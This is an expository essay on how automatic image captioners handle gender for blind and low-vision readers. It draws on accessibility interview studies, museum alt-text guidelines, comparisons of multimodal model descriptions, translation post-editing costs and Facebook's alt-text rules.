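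The participants in Bennett and colleagues' study wanted others to describe them in the words they used for themselves. They thought it was acceptable for a describer to take someone's gender from a social media profile instead of asking. When the describer could not confirm a person's identity, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details, such as hairstyle and clothing, to identity labels. But a few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, as a form of recognition, so describing someone as a "person" can disappoint them even when it is accurate. The study recruited mainly through activist groups, so its participants had probably thought about these questions more than most screen-reader users have.

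The museums' guidelines show how much a reviewer's instructions matter. Both museums tell staff to write "person" by default. Chicago's Museum of Contemporary Art allows a gender word only where gender is "clearly evident and verifiable", while the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York allows one where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". A reviewer who has only a stranger's photograph could rarely write "woman" under the Chicago rule, but often could under the New York one.

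### A reader who cannot see the picture

Suppose a captioning app shows a blind reader the plan "man, sit, bench" and lets them edit it. They can safely change "man" to "person", because "person" will be true if anyone is there. But they learn nothing from the change, and they may delete a correct word. Changing "man" to "woman" requires information from another source, for instance that the picture a friend posted is of her sister.

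Blind people who post their own photographs are much better placed to correct gender errors. Of the 25 people Bennett and colleagues interviewed, 22 posted images at least once a month, and 21 of those added descriptions. A blind woman can correct "man" in a caption of herself with complete confidence without seeing the photograph, while a sighted reviewer can only say that she looks like a woman.

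More recent systems still give blind readers captions with gender errors. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs with OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and three reported problems with gender. The app once mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. Another time, it called a woman with short hair "a person". Xie and colleagues treat both as inaccuracies, but the second caption was true and only less informative than the user wanted. A stricter system would produce more captions of this second kind.

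In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept a diary of their use of an app based on GPT-4o. They caught other mistakes by remembering the room or asking someone sighted, but memory doesn't help with a stranger's photograph. The app's descriptions of their photographs scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but hallucinations occurred in 22% of follow-up questions. Asking the app "Is it really a man?" is easy, but the answer may therefore be less reliable than the original caption.

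Comparing several descriptions works better. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, gave 15 blind and low-vision people descriptions of nine deliberately difficult images and asked them to point out anything unreliable. Participants got one description for some images and nine for others, with three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The nine were either shown as a list or combined into a text that marked where the models' descriptions differed.

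| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per image | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined text with disagreements marked | 2.62 | 3.93 |

With the combined text, participants made 118 reports. Of these, 91 identified a real error or speculation and 13 were false alarms, so participants had not simply become suspicious of everything. But the roughly fivefold increase does not mean that they became five times better at judging any particular caption, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does.

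This test did not cover gender. If some of the nine descriptions called the figure on the bench a man and others a woman, a blind reader would know to doubt both words. But if all the models relied on the same stereotype, their agreement would make a wrong "man" more convincing. This could well happen, since all four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues forced to choose called most of the hairdressers male.

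Being able to edit a plan could also make readers trust a caption too much. Huot and colleagues cite research on summarisation in which control over the output increased people's trust when the topic was unfamiliar. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which blind users sometimes treated AI tools as more authoritative than they were. Editing the plan gives a blind reader more control over the caption but no new evidence about the picture. Stating a gender only where there is good evidence for it would at least avoid adding to the problem.

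### What "person" withholds

A captioner who always writes "person" avoids misgendering people, but also decides on blind readers' behalf to leave out something sighted people see in a photograph at a glance. The Cooper Hewitt guidelines' general rule is to share whatever is visible with people who can't see it. Tracey, whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed, said that if sighted people get clues from a photograph, "we should be given comparable information".

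Missing information can also cause conflict between people. Another participant, Blue, a DeafBlind man, disagreed online with an activist he did not know was a woman, and she told him he was being typical of a man talking to a woman. Of the 25 participants, 19 considered information about appearance extremely important when identity was the topic of conversation. It may matter less in other settings. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) found that what 28 blind and low-vision people wanted from a description depended on where the image appeared. Hanley and colleagues report that on social networks, these participants wanted to know people's gender.

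Some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed worried that mentioning gender in every description would give it more emphasis than a sighted viewer would. The interviewees were also divided about whether AI should describe characteristics such as race and gender. Six favoured releasing such descriptions, nine wanted to wait for improvements, and ten doubted that the descriptions were appropriate.

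Describing visible details is a possible compromise. A caption such as "a person with a beard sitting on a bench" lets readers draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do. Hanley and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the details, and that readers can infer too much from a single one. If red nail polish is the only detail a caption gives about a person, readers may take it as a statement of gender.

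This compromise also fits poorly with the skeletons that Chandu and colleagues use. A skeleton of nouns and verbs can include "beard" but not the "short" in "short hair". A generator given "person" and "beard" may also still write "man", as it may when given "suit" and "tie".

The objection is strongest against a rule that replaces every gender word. It is much weaker when the figure on the bench is too far away to make out, because sighted viewers can't tell the person's gender either, so "person" gives a blind reader the same information they get.

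### The cost of correcting by hand

Translation research has measured how much work gender correction takes. For *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024), 88 people corrected Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German translations of English sentences. Most were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students. For each set of 250 sentences, participants produced one version in which the person was a woman and another in which the person was a man. Nobody edited the same sentence twice, and participants were told to make only essential corrections.

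The table gives the total editing time for 250 sentences, in hours and minutes, and the number of edits per 100 words. "Open" means that the English did not reveal the person's gender.

| Sentences and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, TED talks, open | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
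| Italian, Wikipedia, open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, Wikipedia, open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, Wikipedia, open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, Wikipedia, open, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long to edit as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The paper's summary gives four times as many edits, but the paper's averages do not support that figure. Google Translate usually produced masculine forms, so most masculine versions needed no changes. Editors changed 221 of the 250 sentences for the feminine version and 64 for the masculine version.

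Savoldi and colleagues calculated that, under a common pricing scheme based on the amount of editing, about 5,600 words of Italian would cost €203 in the feminine and €177 in the masculine. If the client pays a fixed rate per word, the price is the same and the translator isn't paid for the extra work. The €26 difference depends on the scheme's price bands, though, because the feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words, just above the point at which the rate rises.

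The Italian results also suggest that supplying gender in advance saves work. When the English sentences from Wikipedia stated that the person was a woman, editors changed 142 of the 250 translations, compared with 243 when gender was unspecified. They still needed more time for translations about women than for those about men. The two sets contained different sentences, so the comparison only indirectly supports putting the right noun in a plan.

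These times do not transfer directly to captions. Every sentence in the test mentioned someone whose gender the translation had to mark, and most were longer than a caption. More importantly, sentences that the editor left unchanged were counted as taking no time, but checking may be most of the work for captions. Idefics3 gave the wrong gender for about 1% of the COCO photographs in the test by Xiang and colleagues, so a reviewer would have to check about a hundred such captions to find one error.

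No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of plan editing. Chandu and colleagues had a program edit their skeletons, so there was no human effort to time, and Huot and colleagues demonstrated their editing tool without measuring how people used it. A fair comparison would have to include the time the reviewer spends looking at the photograph, reading the plan, changing a word, waiting for the new sentence and reading it. Changing one word in a plan is quicker than changing three in a Spanish sentence, but the time saved could easily be lost if the reviewer then has to check the whole caption.

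### Reviewing a plan or a sentence

A reviewer can easily spot a wrong noun in a short plan, but only with the photograph, because a wrong plan can look sensible. Huot and colleagues think simple automatic checks would probably have missed the incorrect item in their blue-sky plan, since the item was fluent and its answer appeared in the source documents.

Plans could save the most work when a system writes captions in several languages. With the English skeletons that Chandu and colleagues use, one reviewer could change "man" to "woman" once and affect the English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Hindi captions. Correcting the finished captions would take six edits by someone who reads all six languages, or a rewriter for each language.

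But many gender errors, such as a wrong pronoun or the wrong Spanish form of "doctor", appear only in the full sentence, because the skeleton doesn't specify pronouns or gendered word forms. A skeleton such as "woman, man, hold, umbrella" also doesn't specify who is holding the umbrella, so a reviewer could approve it and the caption could still give the umbrella to the wrong person.

A reviewer who sees only plans will miss any gender that the generator adds later. Reading the finished captions can catch these additions, but the reviewer must know the language and may overlook a single wrong word ending in a long sentence. A person could approve the nouns in the plan while a program searches the finished captions for gendered words that the plan does not support.

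### Too many pictures to review

People uploaded about 350 million images to Facebook each day, according to a figure Hanley and colleagues cite, while the Museum of Contemporary Art had about 2,500 works to describe. At ten seconds per image, checking one day's Facebook uploads would take about 120,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At that scale, people can write rules for captions but cannot read most of the captions.

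To set the rules for its automatic alt text, Facebook first had thirty people look through a sample of 200,000 photographs and choose the most prominent things in each. The company took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103 of them, including "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", because it considered gender too personal and too dependent on culture to read from a photograph. It kept "beard" and "jewelry", which readers may still interpret as signs of gender. The software mentioned a remaining concept only if its confidence score was at least 80%, with thresholds of up to 98% for sensitive concepts. These details come from Facebook's public statements up to 2021, and the company may have changed its rules since.

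A rule that changes "man" to "person" in every plan, like the automatic edit Chandu and colleagues tested, works the same way. A person decides once what to do with the word, and a program then applies that decision to pictures nobody has looked at. This hardly counts as having a human in the loop unless someone also checks the results.

Reviewers can check a rule by reading a random sample of captions. If they find no errors in 300, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, which still allows for up to 10,000 errors in a million captions. The sample should include captions that the rule left unchanged, where a missed "his" or "boy" would appear. It should also include extra photographs of people whom the rule is likely to handle badly, such as those with hidden faces, because a random sample may contain very few of them. If the rule edits plans, reviewers also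 need to read the finished captions to see what the generator did with the new word.

Even a reviewer who carefully checks a sample of captions cannot tell that a caption has misgendered someone if that person's appearance misled the reviewer. The system needs information from the person in the picture to catch that error. Facebook considered asking the people who upload photographs to approve descriptions, but worried that this would create a lot of work for them and leave blind users feeling indebted. Some people would also have more to correct than others. Tracey told Bennett and colleagues how unpleasant it would be to correct the same misgendering with every upload.

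Stating the correct word once would be less of a burden. Some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed suggested that a platform could, with permission, take pronouns from a user's profile and use them in descriptions. A captioner that plans first could put the matching noun in the skeleton before it writes the sentence. But to do this automatically, the platform has to recognise who is in the photograph. Hanley and colleagues warn that people might then feel pressed to accept facial recognition to avoid a wrong description. Interviewees who had not made their gender public also wanted to control who could read which description, so the right word may depend on the caption's audience as well as on the person pictured.
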